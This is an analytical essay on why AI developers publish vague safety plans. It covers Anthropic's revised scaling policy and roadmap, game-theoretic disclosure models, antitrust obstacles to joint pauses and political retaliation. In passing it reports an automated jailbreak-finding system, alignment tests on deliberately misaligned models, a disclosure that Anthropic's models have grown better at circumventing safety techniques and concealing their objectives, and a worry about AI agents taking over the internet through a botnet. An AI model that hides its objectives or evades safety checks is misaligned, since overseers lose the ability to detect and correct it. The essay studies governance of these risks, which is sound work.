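The announcement is fairly candid. Anthropic admits it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, and says it rejected this because it would have undermined the spirit of the policy. It also explains the "zone of ambiguity" in its biological tests. Its models now pass most of the quick tests, so it can't make a strong argument that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous.

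The forecast in the last row would have been much harder for the company to publish. When Karnofsky writes that no frontier company will pause significantly because of such a policy, his prediction includes his employer. If Anthropic published the same sentence, readers would take it as an announcement that Anthropic wouldn't pause.

Karnofsky also mentions a private document about the circumstances in which a company should pause alone, which he may turn into a public piece. So at least one person at Anthropic had written about this in more depth than he or the company had published, which gives some support to the strong form of the thesis. But he has very low confidence that anyone could turn those circumstances into workable criteria, because too much depends on the politics of the time and on who would find the evidence convincing. A company might hesitate to adopt a rule that its own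 author doubts, even if it weren't worried about having to revise the rule later.

### Three parts with different costs

According to Karnofsky, the old table of capability thresholds and required safeguards had to serve three purposes: recommending what the world should do to make AI safe, giving the company a structure for assessing risk in public, and pushing staff to finish safeguards on time. Version 3.0 covers each in a separate part of the policy.

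The industry recommendations are demanding, but Anthropic doesn't promise to follow them unilaterally, so it breaks no promise if it doesn't. Risk Reports mostly cover existing models and safeguards, which keeps down the chance of having to change a promise. The company may change the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, though it says it will try not to lower a goal just because it can't meet it.

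A few conditional promises remain. Anthropic will delay development and deployment if it has, or will soon have, a model past its threshold for automated research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. The delay will last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The promise therefore applies when a delay would harm the company least. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals would create similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report.

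Anthropic revised the policy three times in the 29 months between version 1.0 and version 3.0, and four times in the five months afterwards. Most of the recent revisions are small. Version 3.1, for example, clarified that "doubling the rate of progress" refers to AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. Still, their frequency suggests that changing the text has become easier for the company.

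### What the Roadmap contains

If a high R was keeping Anthropic vague, the Roadmap should be more specific than the policy it partly replaced, and in some ways it is. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of goals the company has completed, changed or dropped, gives a target date for each and usually states how confident the company was of meeting it. Five of the goals set in February 2026 are no longer on the Roadmap.

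| Goal | Target date | Outcome, as Anthropic reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Begin one to three ambitious "moonshot" security projects | 1 April 2026 | Two projects under way by 2 April. The first phase of one later slipped from 15 May to 30 September. |
| Write an internal report on how long to keep customer data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March. Anthropic then decided against a follow-up goal. |
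| Publish proposals for regulation that grows stricter as risks increase | 1 July 2026 | Met by the company's Advanced AI Framework, according to an update on 8 July. |
| Check that Claude's training and behaviour match its published constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly met, then retired on 19 October. |
| Build a system that finds ways round Claude's safeguards better than outside testers do | 1 January 2027 | Finished on 6 October. |

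The last goal shows how specific the Roadmap can be. Anthropic pays outsiders who find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. It had "moderate confidence" that it could build an internal method at least as good as all these participants combined. It then compared an automated system with the best human submissions on eight questions, using three generations of its filters against biological-weapons requests. The system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other, and it took one or two days, while the outside testers had taken weeks or months. Anthropic designed the test and judged the result, but it had published the goal and how it would be judged eight months earlier.

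The company also keeps a public log of changes, with reasons. One entry only corrects a date. When the company delayed the moonshot project, it explained that it had moved people to more ordinary security work, and that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within a year or two. Under an older policy, that delay might have meant a formal revision and an argument about a broken commitment.

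A good record on these goals is less impressive than it looks, because the company chose them partly for being achievable. Karnofsky says the team asked whether the people needed for each goal thought it was doable. He compares this to a runner who runs faster when aiming for a personal record than for a world record. He may be right about motivation, but the method tends to leave out problems that nobody knows how to solve.

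Alignment is the clearest example. Under the retired goal, Anthropic was to check a representative sample of its training data against Claude's constitution, the document that describes how it wants the model to behave. It ran the check, found nothing that its existing reviews had missed, and stopped doing it routinely, which seems sensible. It had also tested its alignment arguments on deliberately misaligned models, though less extensively than it intended. Anthropic says it is still considering which alignment goals would be most effective, and the Roadmap of 19 October has none with a target date. The remaining promise is a minimum one, to update the public constitution within 90 days of deploying models trained on a new one.

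In the same Roadmap, Anthropic says its systems could plausibly automate the work of large, top-tier research teams "as soon as early 2027". So the alignment section is nearly empty a few months before a stage when alignment would matter a great deal. The furthest target date, 1 July 2027, is for a broad security goal. Under a new policy goal on the pace of AI development, Anthropic will, by 15 January 2027, either publish a proposal or explain why it decided not to, which makes the goal almost impossible to fail to meet.

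Making promises easier to revise does seem to have produced more specific goals for roughly the next year, with dates and sometimes tests, but it hasn't produced a plan for the later stages. Anthropic can change the Roadmap fairly easily, so it would be a natural place for a best guess about what to do once AI systems carry out most of the research. The public version omits some sensitive material, which may include a few details of this kind. But if the difficulty of revising promises were the only obstacle, more of these guesses should have appeared by now, and this favours the weak form of the thesis.

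### Whether unwelcome findings became easier

Karnofsky expected the new system to make risk assessment more honest, since a bad finding would no longer force the company to pause. The first good test came in November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes an amendment to Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 10 November, in which the company says it has met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. The company based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, though it called that assessment uncertain.

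Under the old policy, a similar finding would have called for protections that Karnofsky thought the company could provide only by pausing. Anthropic was now willing to announce its finding based on a forecast, without waiting for a model that clearly crossed the threshold. Karnofsky had predicted this, but the company also had other reasons to make the announcement. It was nine days from its stock market listing, when leaving out an important fact could be expensive.

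METR had also just published an outside review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the early warning threshold already. Removing the automatic pause may have reduced the pressure on Anthropic to reach a reassuring conclusion, but a company can have other reasons to reach one, so METR's review was still a useful check.

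### The case for promises that are hard to break

Odysseus asks to be tied up because he knows he will later want to get free. An AI developer might be similarly tempted to abandon a promise when a rival is close behind and a dangerous AI system is nearly ready to sell. A promise that is easy to change is then of little use. Critics of version 3.0 can therefore accept everything in the model about R and still object to lowering R.

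Their objection exposes a weakness in the model, which treats g as fixed. If the company's R falls from 20 to 4, the expected cost of a specific promise falls from 10 to 2, and publishing seems to bring a net gain of 5. But g depends partly on readers believing that the company will keep its word. If they stop believing it and g falls to 1.5, the company gains nothing by publishing. A lower R may also raise r, because staff won't work as hard to keep a promise they can easily revise.

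Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic has "almost no meaningful commitments at all" about releasing models, even if it does everything its policy describes. Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety, but it also decides whether the argument is good. He accepts that nobody can list every red line in advance, but thinks it is a bad sign if a company can't name any.

Eight months after version 3.0, the change was still hurting Anthropic's reputation. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company's approach to AI legislation, included the abandoned commitment to slow or stop in a list of complaints that appears in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei replied by listing sacrifices Anthropic had made, such as delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. These decisions are good evidence about the people now in charge, but weaker evidence about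 what the company would do under other leaders or much greater pressure, which are the situations a binding promise is meant for.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the policy "a public commitment", but Anthropic had reserved the right to change it and did so before a model triggered the highest requirements. In that narrow sense, it did not break its commitment. Critics understandably call the change a broken promise, because anyone who had counted on the company to stop at the thresholds for those requirements lost that assurance as the thresholds came near. Anthropic said openly that it wanted to restructure the policy before it reached them.

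Karnofsky's main reply is that the promise would have failed anyway. A company with little interest in safety would abandon it once it became expensive. One that cared about safety might do harm by keeping it, because some competitors would use its pause to get ahead. He also doesn't expect a lone pause to alarm governments into acting. Evidence that a developer can't rule out a catastrophe is much weaker than evidence that one is likely, so he thinks the company would look "deluded and over-alarmist" in the present political climate.

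He also thinks rigid rules can make safety work worse. People who consider a rule unreasonable may follow its wording while ignoring its purpose, and staff may spend months on a safeguard that turns out to matter less than something else. He disputes that Anthropic can change its policy whenever it likes, pointing out how long version 3.0 took. He wants future revisions to meet some resistance, though less than version 3.0 did, and he wants readers to judge each change on its merits without assuming that a looser policy is worse.

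Both sides can cite the same policy as evidence. Karnofsky and Anthropic each credit the old version with making the company's models much harder to jailbreak for help with biological and chemical weapons. The work required many teams with other priorities to cooperate, and Karnofsky doubts it would have happened without something like the policy.

The pause would cost far more than the jailbreak safeguards. A company that looks only at costs will keep a promise if keeping it costs less than R, the cost of changing it. If R is 20, the company would build jailbreak safeguards that cost 8, but it would revise its policy rather than accept a pause that costs 100. If this is roughly right, the critics are correct that costly promises can work, and Karnofsky is correct that the promise to pause wouldn't have held. Embarrassment is probably enough to make a company finish an awkward engineering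 project, but it isn't likely to make the company stop for years while its rivals continue.

GovAI narrowly agrees with Karnofsky. It prefers honesty about a company's constraints to commitments the company won't follow, but it worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without offering anything in return. If they do, the revision will add risks that Anthropic doesn't bear alone, and the company's own R doesn't include them.

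Karnofsky's forecast about pauses was soon partly tested. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 that it had delayed the first main phase of training its next model by at least six weeks. It had also recently paused the general release of new frontier models. It will now wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones.

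Karnofsky's forecast still holds, because he predicted only that a policy like the RSP would not cause any company to slow down significantly. Amodei presented the delay as voluntary and not prompted by a safety incident. But Anthropic did slow down somewhat without a binding promise, which counts against the more pessimistic view that only such a promise could make it slow down.

Amodei (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026) still calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He describes Anthropic's recent measures as first steps that the company hopes to formalise over time. A company that tries a measure before promising it finds out what it requires, so it is less likely to have to revise the promise. It may also end up promising less. Amodei recommends a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has started with 14 days.

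## Rivals, customers and governments as readers

When Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had delayed a training run by at least six weeks, everyone heard the news at once. Officials learned that the company would slow down without an order, customers learned that the next model would probably come later, and rivals learned that they had some time to catch up. A published plan reaches the same readers earlier, so a rival can prepare for a pause before it happens.

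### One statement, two readers

Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send, binds no one and can't be verified. In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, Farrell and Gibbons (1989) model a sender who knows something that two audiences don't. Each audience makes a decision that affects the sender. The paper compares what the sender can credibly tell each audience alone with what it can tell both together.

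Suppose only a developer knows whether it would stop training if a model failed test X. A regulator is deciding whether to reserve a team of inspectors, who could check the repairs and help training resume sooner. A rival is deciding whether to rent extra computing capacity to win customers during a pause. The invented numbers below show what the developer gains or loses when each reader learns the truth instead of believing the opposite.

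| What the developer would really do | Regulator learns the truth | Rival learns the truth | Both learn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | +3 | −5 | −2 |
| Keep training | +1 | +2 | +3 |

If only the regulator is listening, the developer tells the truth about whether it would pause training. It wants inspectors if it would pause, and doesn't want to host them for no benefit if it wouldn't. If only the rival is listening, the developer would claim that it would keep training whether or not that was true, so the rival would ignore the claim.

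A developer that publicly admits it would pause gains 3 from the regulator but loses 5 to the rival, so it does better by denying this or saying nothing useful. The regulator can work this out, so it can't rely on the public statement, although the developer would have answered honestly in private. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion.

A second audience can also make a sender more honest. If the developer would lose only 2 from the rival's extra capacity, admitting the truth in public would leave it 1 ahead, and both readers could believe the admission. A developer should therefore be more open about pausing when the pause is short or its customers are slow to switch.

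In this two-state model, a sender who would be honest with each audience in private is also honest in public, but this isn't true in general. McLean's master's thesis, *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences* (2008), finds cases with three types of sender in which private talk is informative and public talk isn't.

Sometimes a company could speak honestly in public but does better by staying vague. Suppose readers think there is a 50 per cent chance that a developer would pause training. A bank will buy its product only if the chance is below 60 per cent, and officials will hold off on stricter rules only if it is above 40 per cent. While the developer stays vague, the bank buys and the officials wait. A clear answer would either lose the bank's business or bring stricter rules. Farrell and Gibbons describe a boss who wants both candidates for a promotion to stay at the firm, so he doesn't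 tell them who will get it. A developer can do much the same by promising "appropriate measures, which may include pausing training".

The model leaves out reputation and law, including California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. But the developer in the example is hiding its willingness to pause. A company that pauses more readily than its framework requires is still following it, so this requirement doesn't make the developer disclose that willingness.

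When public talk fails in this way, Farrell and Gibbons expect the sender to tell one audience privately. The confidential reports under the EU's Code of Practice let developers do that.

### Why silence isn't proof of a bad plan

Readers could assume the worst about any company that keeps quiet. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 how this assumption can force nearly everyone to disclose, a process economists call unravelling. Suppose an auditor gives the safety plans of five developers scores of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, and each developer can publish its certificate or keep it private. If all five keep quiet, readers assume the average, 60, so the developers with 80 and 100 publish. The average among the other three is 40, so the developer with 60 publishes. That leaves an average of 30, so the developer with 40 publishes too. Readers can then infer that the one developer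 still silent scored 20.

In 1983 Robert Verrecchia showed that disclosure can stop before every company has published if publishing is costly. A company then publishes only if its news is good enough to cover the cost. Suppose publishing a certificate costs each developer the equivalent of 25 points, because rivals can use what it contains. The developer with 100 keeps 75 and the developer with 80 keeps 55, and both still do better by publishing. The developer with 60 would keep only 35, but readers would assume 40 if it stayed silent with the two weakest, so it stays silent. The threshold for publishing is now between 60 and 80, and a higher cost would raise it further.

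Readers still think less of a company that doesn't publish its plan, but they can't tell whether the plan scored 20 or 60. A company can therefore keep a respectable plan private for the same reason as a poor one.

Unravelling also happens only if readers know that a company has something to disclose and can check what it discloses. Often neither is true of safety plans. A silent company may have no plan, and no auditor can certify what a company will do with a system that nobody has built. A company might keep a good plan private because disclosing it could harm the company, but its silence is not evidence that it has one.

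### Four kinds of detail

**Conditions for pausing** hurt the company that publishes them if a rival can exploit the pause. Anthropic mostly describes pauses that a rival can't exploit. It promises to delay only when it has a clear lead, which means rivals are too far behind to benefit much. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes a passage in which Anthropic also expects to slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably do the same. The model would predict these conditions, but a company that simply thought pausing alone was pointless would choose the same ones.

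It isn't clear how much a company would lose by pausing alone. An article in Hindustan Times argues that slower progress would barely affect Anthropic's revenue, because its current models are good enough for most business customers. Zvi Mowshowitz, however, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company as telling investors that its core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Both could be right, since a two-year pause could do far more damage than a six-week one.

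Security weaknesses are the clearest case for keeping quiet. If a developer announces that it can't protect its model weights from a well-funded state until 2028, that state learns how long it has to steal them. The developer should tell its regulator and outside evaluators, but nearly everyone benefits if it tells nobody else. It can still give a general warning. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), for example, reports that Anthropic discloses that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. Investors can learn from this that the problem exists without a thief or saboteur learning much.

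**Expected capability dates** are less harmful to publish, because many readers welcome them. An early date can attract investors and staff, and it gives officials a reason to act soon. Anthropic has published an expected date of early 2027 for systems that could plausibly automate the work of large research teams. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. A rival would find it much more useful to know when a particular product will be ready, which it can't learn from either date. Fear of rivals therefore can't explain why a company would leave out rough dates altogether.

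Developers might disclose their **chances of failure** one after another if anyone could check the figures. Suppose three developers privately put the chance that their safety plans will fail at 2, 10 and 30 per cent. If they could prove it, the safest would publish first and the next would follow. But without proof, the most dangerous developer could also claim 2 per cent, and the one that honestly says 10 would look worse than a rival that says nothing. Nolan reports that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent, but that covers everyone's AI, so it isn't an estimate for Anthropic's own plan. In the S-1, the company says only that people "within our organization" share the concern about catastrophic or existential risks.

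### Agreeing on a pace with rivals

Developers could agree to pause together so that none of them loses ground to the others, but US antitrust law makes this risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal "per se", whatever the reasons for them. Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, thinks a court could see a joint pause as a limit on output.

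A company that pauses on its own raises little concern because there is no agreement, while a formal pact raises the most. Felstead also considers an arrangement in which each developer has a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. He finds this easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. The parts that would make a pause effective, such as notification, verification and penalties for leaving, would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

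Good intentions might not be a defense in an antitrust case. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public, because the Sherman Act assumes that competition is beneficial. Felstead acknowledges that a court might be more lenient about catastrophic AI risks. But a company's lawyers would have to weigh that chance against years of litigation and damages of three times the plaintiffs' proven losses.

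In September 2026 Amodei proposed that developers in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. He acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging". *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide from the law firm Holland & Knight, quotes his footnote suggesting "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". It adds that an existing law on joint research offers only partial protection, and that a court would view an agreement to slow down very differently from an agreement to fund safety research while each company sets its own timetable.

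Six days after the essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. Their complaint relies on executives' public statements and press reports, with no leaked documents, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and Sam Altman's response as an acceptance. They cite the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. Altman had said OpenAI wouldn't wait for an exemption, and the company's policy chief confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

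A court may well reject these allegations, but the lawsuit still gives companies a reason to keep any public proposal for a joint pause vague. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic's and OpenAI's proposals lacked details such as a trigger, and these are the details that would make a proposal look most like a contract. Antitrust law is a much weaker excuse for a company's failure to say when it would pause alone.

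Lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies have asked whether the proposed antitrust waiver would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that the regulation Amodei wants would burden new companies far more than established ones. This suspicion is reasonable, since a slowdown that also bound the makers of cheaper open models would protect Anthropic's sales. But that benefit doesn't show that the safety concern is insincere, and according to Stan even the plaintiffs don't allege that it is.

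David Sacks, formerly Donald Trump's chief AI adviser, offered a simpler answer, that companies wanting to slow down should do so on their own. That avoids the antitrust problem but leaves each company exposed to its rivals. Felstead suggests that Congress could instead require developers to stop at specified thresholds, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. He considers this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

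### Officials who may retaliate

Anthropic warns investors in its S-1 that its safety views could make it a political target. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* that, according to the filing, the company's public positions, advocacy and executives' statements "have attracted, and may continue to attract, criticism from influential political figures". Possible consequences include investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts or in visa decisions for its staff. The filing doesn't name Trump, who had attacked Amodei in a post the month before.

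Two disputes in 2026 made the warning more than a formality. In February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models because the company would not allow every lawful use of them. It had refused to permit their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In August, a district court largely sided with the company and called the government's actions retaliatory. A divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and by late October Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

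The other dispute began in June, when the Commerce Department imposed worldwide export restrictions on two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both for all customers to make sure it complied, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. The department lifted the restrictions later that month. Semafor reports that Anthropic had dismissed the White House's concern that people could get around Fable 5's safeguards.

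Mint reports that government contracts bring in less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's revenue. But MLex's *Anthropic could lose billions from US government retaliation, company says* reports that the company has said it could lose billions of dollars if the US government retaliates. Most of the loss would presumably come from commercial customers delaying purchases, going elsewhere or demanding extra protection in their contracts.

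Neither dispute was about a published plan for superhuman AI, so both are only indirect evidence that publishing one would bring retaliation. The February dispute is the closer case, because Anthropic had named two uses it would refuse and the government punished it for refusing. Vaguer terms might have delayed the dispute, but probably only until the military asked for one of those uses.

In the earlier example, the developer gained 3 when the regulator learned it would pause, because the regulator responded with help. If officials instead saw a pause as sabotage of the race with China, the 3 might become −2, and the developer would hide its plans from the regulator even in private. In September, Trump dismissed the safety concerns by saying "Whoever wins AI wins", according to Hindustan Times.

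Despite political pressure, Anthropic tells investors that it expects to keep speaking out on AI policy. Semafor observes that most of its fights with the White House have improved its reputation among the engineers it wants to recruit. The pressure may affect Anthropic's tone more than its willingness to speak. In an earlier company statement, Amodei responded to what he called "inaccurate claims" about its policy positions by including a section on where the company agreed with the Trump administration.

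### What a personal post changes

Rivals and regulators can read a researcher's blog post as easily as a company's framework, but they can't be sure the post describes what the company will do. This uncertainty can protect the company if rivals need more confidence than regulators do before acting.

Suppose the regulator and the rival both start with a 30 per cent estimate of the chance that the developer would pause. An official statement would raise this to 90 per cent, and a researcher's post would raise it to 45 per cent. The regulator will reserve inspectors at 40 per cent, because an idle inspector costs little. The rival will rent extra capacity only at 60 per cent, because idle computers cost a lot. Both would act after an official statement, but only the regulator would act after the post. The developer would then gain the 3 from the regulator's preparation without losing the 5 from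 the rival's expansion, so the post would have much the same effect as telling the regulator privately. If the rival needed less confidence than the regulator, the post would do more harm than good.

A researcher also has more freedom to discuss a joint pause. In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman says that OpenAI "may have to pace the rate of AI development". Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, goes further and argues that people will survive only if developers coordinate to slow down. A rival could hardly accept Gao's proposal as an offer because Gao, unlike Altman, can't commit OpenAI to anything. This difference helps explain why the plaintiffs built their case on what executives said.

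The protection weakens when readers have other reasons to think a post reflects company policy. Bowman wrote with permission and drew on leadership discussions, so a rival would take *The Checklist* more seriously than an ordinary employee's guess. A rival would also find several colleagues who independently described the same trigger more convincing than one. If a company regularly let researchers announce its intentions unofficially, rivals would soon treat their posts as official.

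Some details, such as security weaknesses, are about as dangerous in a researcher's own post as in an official one. A thief who reads that a developer's model weights are poorly protected needs to know only whether this is true, and a disclaimer that the post isn't company policy may even make the researcher seem more candid.

Uncertainty about whether a researcher's opinion is company policy also gives a lab little protection against hostile politicians. A rival that confuses the two may waste a fortune on computers, but a politician loses very little by making the same mistake or pretending to. In September 2026, according to Hindustan Times, warnings from Anthropic's own researchers that AI might wipe out humanity within years spread from Silicon Valley to the evening news.

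## One author against many approvers

Even a company with nothing to fear from courts, investors, rivals or officials might publish a vague plan, because several people have to approve the text. They might include lawyers, security staff, the heads of research and policy, and the chief executive. Each can have a good reason to remove a sentence, and together they may remove most of the plan.

### Ten claims and eight approvers

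Suppose each approver independently strikes out any given specific claim in a draft plan with probability 0.1. A claim then gets past one approver with probability 0.9, and past eight with probability 0.9^8, or about 0.43.

| | One approver | Eight approvers |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that survive, on average | 9 | 4.3 |
| Links between neighbouring claims that survive, out of nine | 7.3 | 1.7 |
| Chance that all ten claims survive | 35% | 0.02% |

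In this example, nobody wants to hide anything and each approver accepts nine claims in ten, but the whole plan passes about once in 4,600 attempts.

A list of ten security measures is still useful after approvers cut six. Cuts do more damage to an end-to-end plan, because each step relies on the one before it. If an approver removes the test for whether AI researchers are trustworthy, the next step, in which the AIs take over alignment research, is no longer justified. In the table's second row, a link is therefore intact only if both of the claims it connects remain.

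The figure of 0.1 is invented, but it may be roughly right. Bowman expected most people at Anthropic to dispute at least a few major points in *The Checklist*. A colleague who disputed three of his 25 goals would be disputing 12 per cent of them, but wouldn't necessarily delete them.

The calculation also assumes that approvers decide independently and judge each claim separately. If all eight always object to the same claims, the results are the same as with one approver. If each approver instead accepts or rejects the draft as a whole, with a 10 per cent chance of rejection, the average number of surviving claims is still 4.3, but the complete plan survives 43 per cent of the time.

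Objections probably cluster on a few claims. Suppose no approver objects to seven of the ten claims, but each has a one-in-three chance of striking each of the other three, which keeps the average at 0.1. About 7.1 claims survive eight approvers, so the editing looks light, but each contentious claim has only a 4 per cent chance of surviving. If those three claims are the trigger for a pause, the chance of failure and the end state, the published document will usually lack them and still look much like a real safety framework. Drafters also learn which claims get struck, and may leave them out of even the first draft.

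Bowman had permission to publish, so he presumably had at least one approver. The column for one approver therefore fits him better than a column for no approvers would.

### Why reasons are harder to approve than measures

*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes three workers who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Each will vote for the guard only if they think the danger is serious, the guard would work and the loss of pay is bearable. Three executives deciding whether to plan a pause in training could split their votes in the same pattern.

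| | Is the danger serious? | Would a pause reduce it? | Could the company afford it? | Plan a pause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of research | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Head of product | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Head of finance | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each executive opposes a pause for a consistent reason. The head of research thinks rivals would carry on, the head of product doubts the danger, and the head of finance expects the money to run out. But only one executive holds each objection, so if the company published every majority view, its plan would read: "The danger is serious, a pause would reduce it, and we could afford one. We do not plan to pause." This kind of inconsistency between majority views is called the discursive dilemma. The easiest way to remove it is to delete the plan's first sentence, which leaves the decision not to pause without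 reasons.

The dilemma can also arise when any one of several reasons would be enough. Suppose all three executives want to log everything the company's AI agents do. One wants to catch misaligned models, another wants to catch thieves, and the third wants to find out why the agents keep breaking software. Each thinks the other two reasons are weak. They would approve the measure unanimously but reject each reason for it by two votes to one. The company can then publish "we will log all agent activity", but its executives can't agree on an explanation to go with it. Without one, readers have no way to judge whether the logging works, or what should replace it if it fails.

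List and Pettit prove that this problem extends beyond majority voting. They consider rules that accept any combination of rational individual views, count all members equally and treat every proposition the same way. No such rule can guarantee that the group's views will be complete and consistent and will include everything that follows from them.

A group can keep its views consistent by requiring unanimity, but it will then have no view on many questions. A sign-off chain in which everyone has a veto works in much the same way. Requiring only a large majority doesn't help much with a long plan. Under List and Pettit's result, guaranteeing consistency across k connected propositions requires support from more than (k − 1)/k of the group. For ten propositions that is more than nine-tenths, so in a group of eight approvers, all eight would have to agree.

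A group can also let one person decide. An employee who writes alone already has that power, so a personal plan can connect its steps. List and Pettit observe that directors implicitly have similar authority in many companies, so a chief executive could overrule everyone else and settle the plan. The dilemma therefore makes a plan vague only if the leaders want or need one another's agreement. The leaders could also avoid some of the dilemma by publishing probabilities, since the theorem covers only yes-or-no judgements.

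This complicates the choice between the strong and weak forms of the thesis. A company might have several complete plans in its files, each written by a different person, without having adopted any of them. It would be misleading to say that such a company is hiding its plan or that nobody there has made one.

### Evidence of disagreement

People can approve the same words while disagreeing about what they mean. Anthropic's staff, for example, read its ASL-3 security standard in two ways, and only the stricter reading covered skilled insiders. Karnofsky thinks the company probably met the looser reading even without one of its main new defences, a limit on how fast data can leave its network. A more exact standard would have exposed this disagreement earlier, though it might have taken longer to approve.

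According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*, Anthropic reports another internal disagreement in its S-1, over whether its models might have moral status, and warns that the outcome could affect its business. The company doesn't take a side. Bowman was able to state a position in *The Checklist*, where he made the welfare of AI systems a major priority.

Published estimates of the overall risk are weaker evidence, because Hubinger's figure overlaps with Amodei's and the two men may not have had the same event or period in mind. Still, a company would have to agree internally on the event and period before giving one official number, while an employee can choose a definition and give a number right away.

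### The Federal Reserve's statement and its members' speeches

The US Federal Reserve publishes both kinds of text on the same subject. Its rate-setting body, the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), has 19 participants, 12 of whom vote at any one time, and issues a joint statement after each of its eight scheduled meetings a year. Its members also give speeches, often 20 or more each per year (Swanson and Jayawickrema, 2025, *Speeches by the Fed Chair Are More Important Than FOMC Announcements*).

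Kevin Warsh made the Fed's joint statement much less specific at his first meeting as chair, in June 2026, when he sharply cut it and removed its guidance about future interest rates (Rugaber 2026, *Warsh's gamble*). But the Fed also released its officials' individual forecasts. Nine of the 18 expected the rate to rise by at least a quarter of a percentage point that year, according to Business Standard's *A new US Fed*. Warsh didn't submit a forecast. He thinks published forecasts constrain the committee, according to Hindustan Times' *Kevin Warsh Wants the Fed to Stop Explaining Everything*. AI companies have much the same worry about revising a promise.

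Warsh himself wanted a shorter statement, so this isn't an example of approvers gradually removing specifics from a text. It does show that an official document can contain specific views that the institution hasn't agreed on. The Bank of England goes further by requiring each of its nine rate-setters to explain their view in the published minutes, according to its former head of communications, Peacock, in *Will Warsh's call for a quieter Fed create more or less market noise?* An AI developer could similarly publish its senior researchers' estimates of risk side by side without endorsing any of them.

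#### What the speeches add

Djourelova, Ferroni and colleagues (2025), in *One Fed, Many Voices*, studied 481 speeches that FOMC participants gave between 2007 and 2018. They measured how closely each speech's wording matched the chair's most recent press conference. To gauge how much the speech changed traders' expectations about interest rates, they measured how far interest-rate futures moved between ten minutes before it and twenty minutes after it.

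On average, these surprises had no significant effect on share prices or expected inflation, but the effect depended on how closely the speech matched the chair's message. When a speech close to the chair's message led traders to expect higher rates, short-term yields rose, while expected inflation and share prices fell, which is the usual response to tighter monetary policy. When a speech that differed from the chair's message led traders to expect higher rates, expected inflation and share prices rose.

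The speeches that agreed with the chair were therefore worth giving, even though they repeated much of what the chair had said. The Chicago Fed's *Communicating Monetary Policy by Committee* (2025), a summary by the same researchers, suggests that these speeches may show that the committee broadly supports its policy. It describes speeches that differed from the chair's as noise that weakens the policy, but also discusses the more favourable explanation that traders took them as news about the economy. For instance, if an official unexpectedly calls for higher rates, traders may conclude that growth is stronger than they thought.

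If several Anthropic researchers explained the same pause trigger in their own words in personal safety plans, readers would have more reason to believe the company meant it. If one researcher proposed a much lower trigger, readers might learn something about the danger, or only that the staff disagreed. The Fed study can't show which kind of plan is more accurate, because it measures how markets reacted, not whether the speakers were right.

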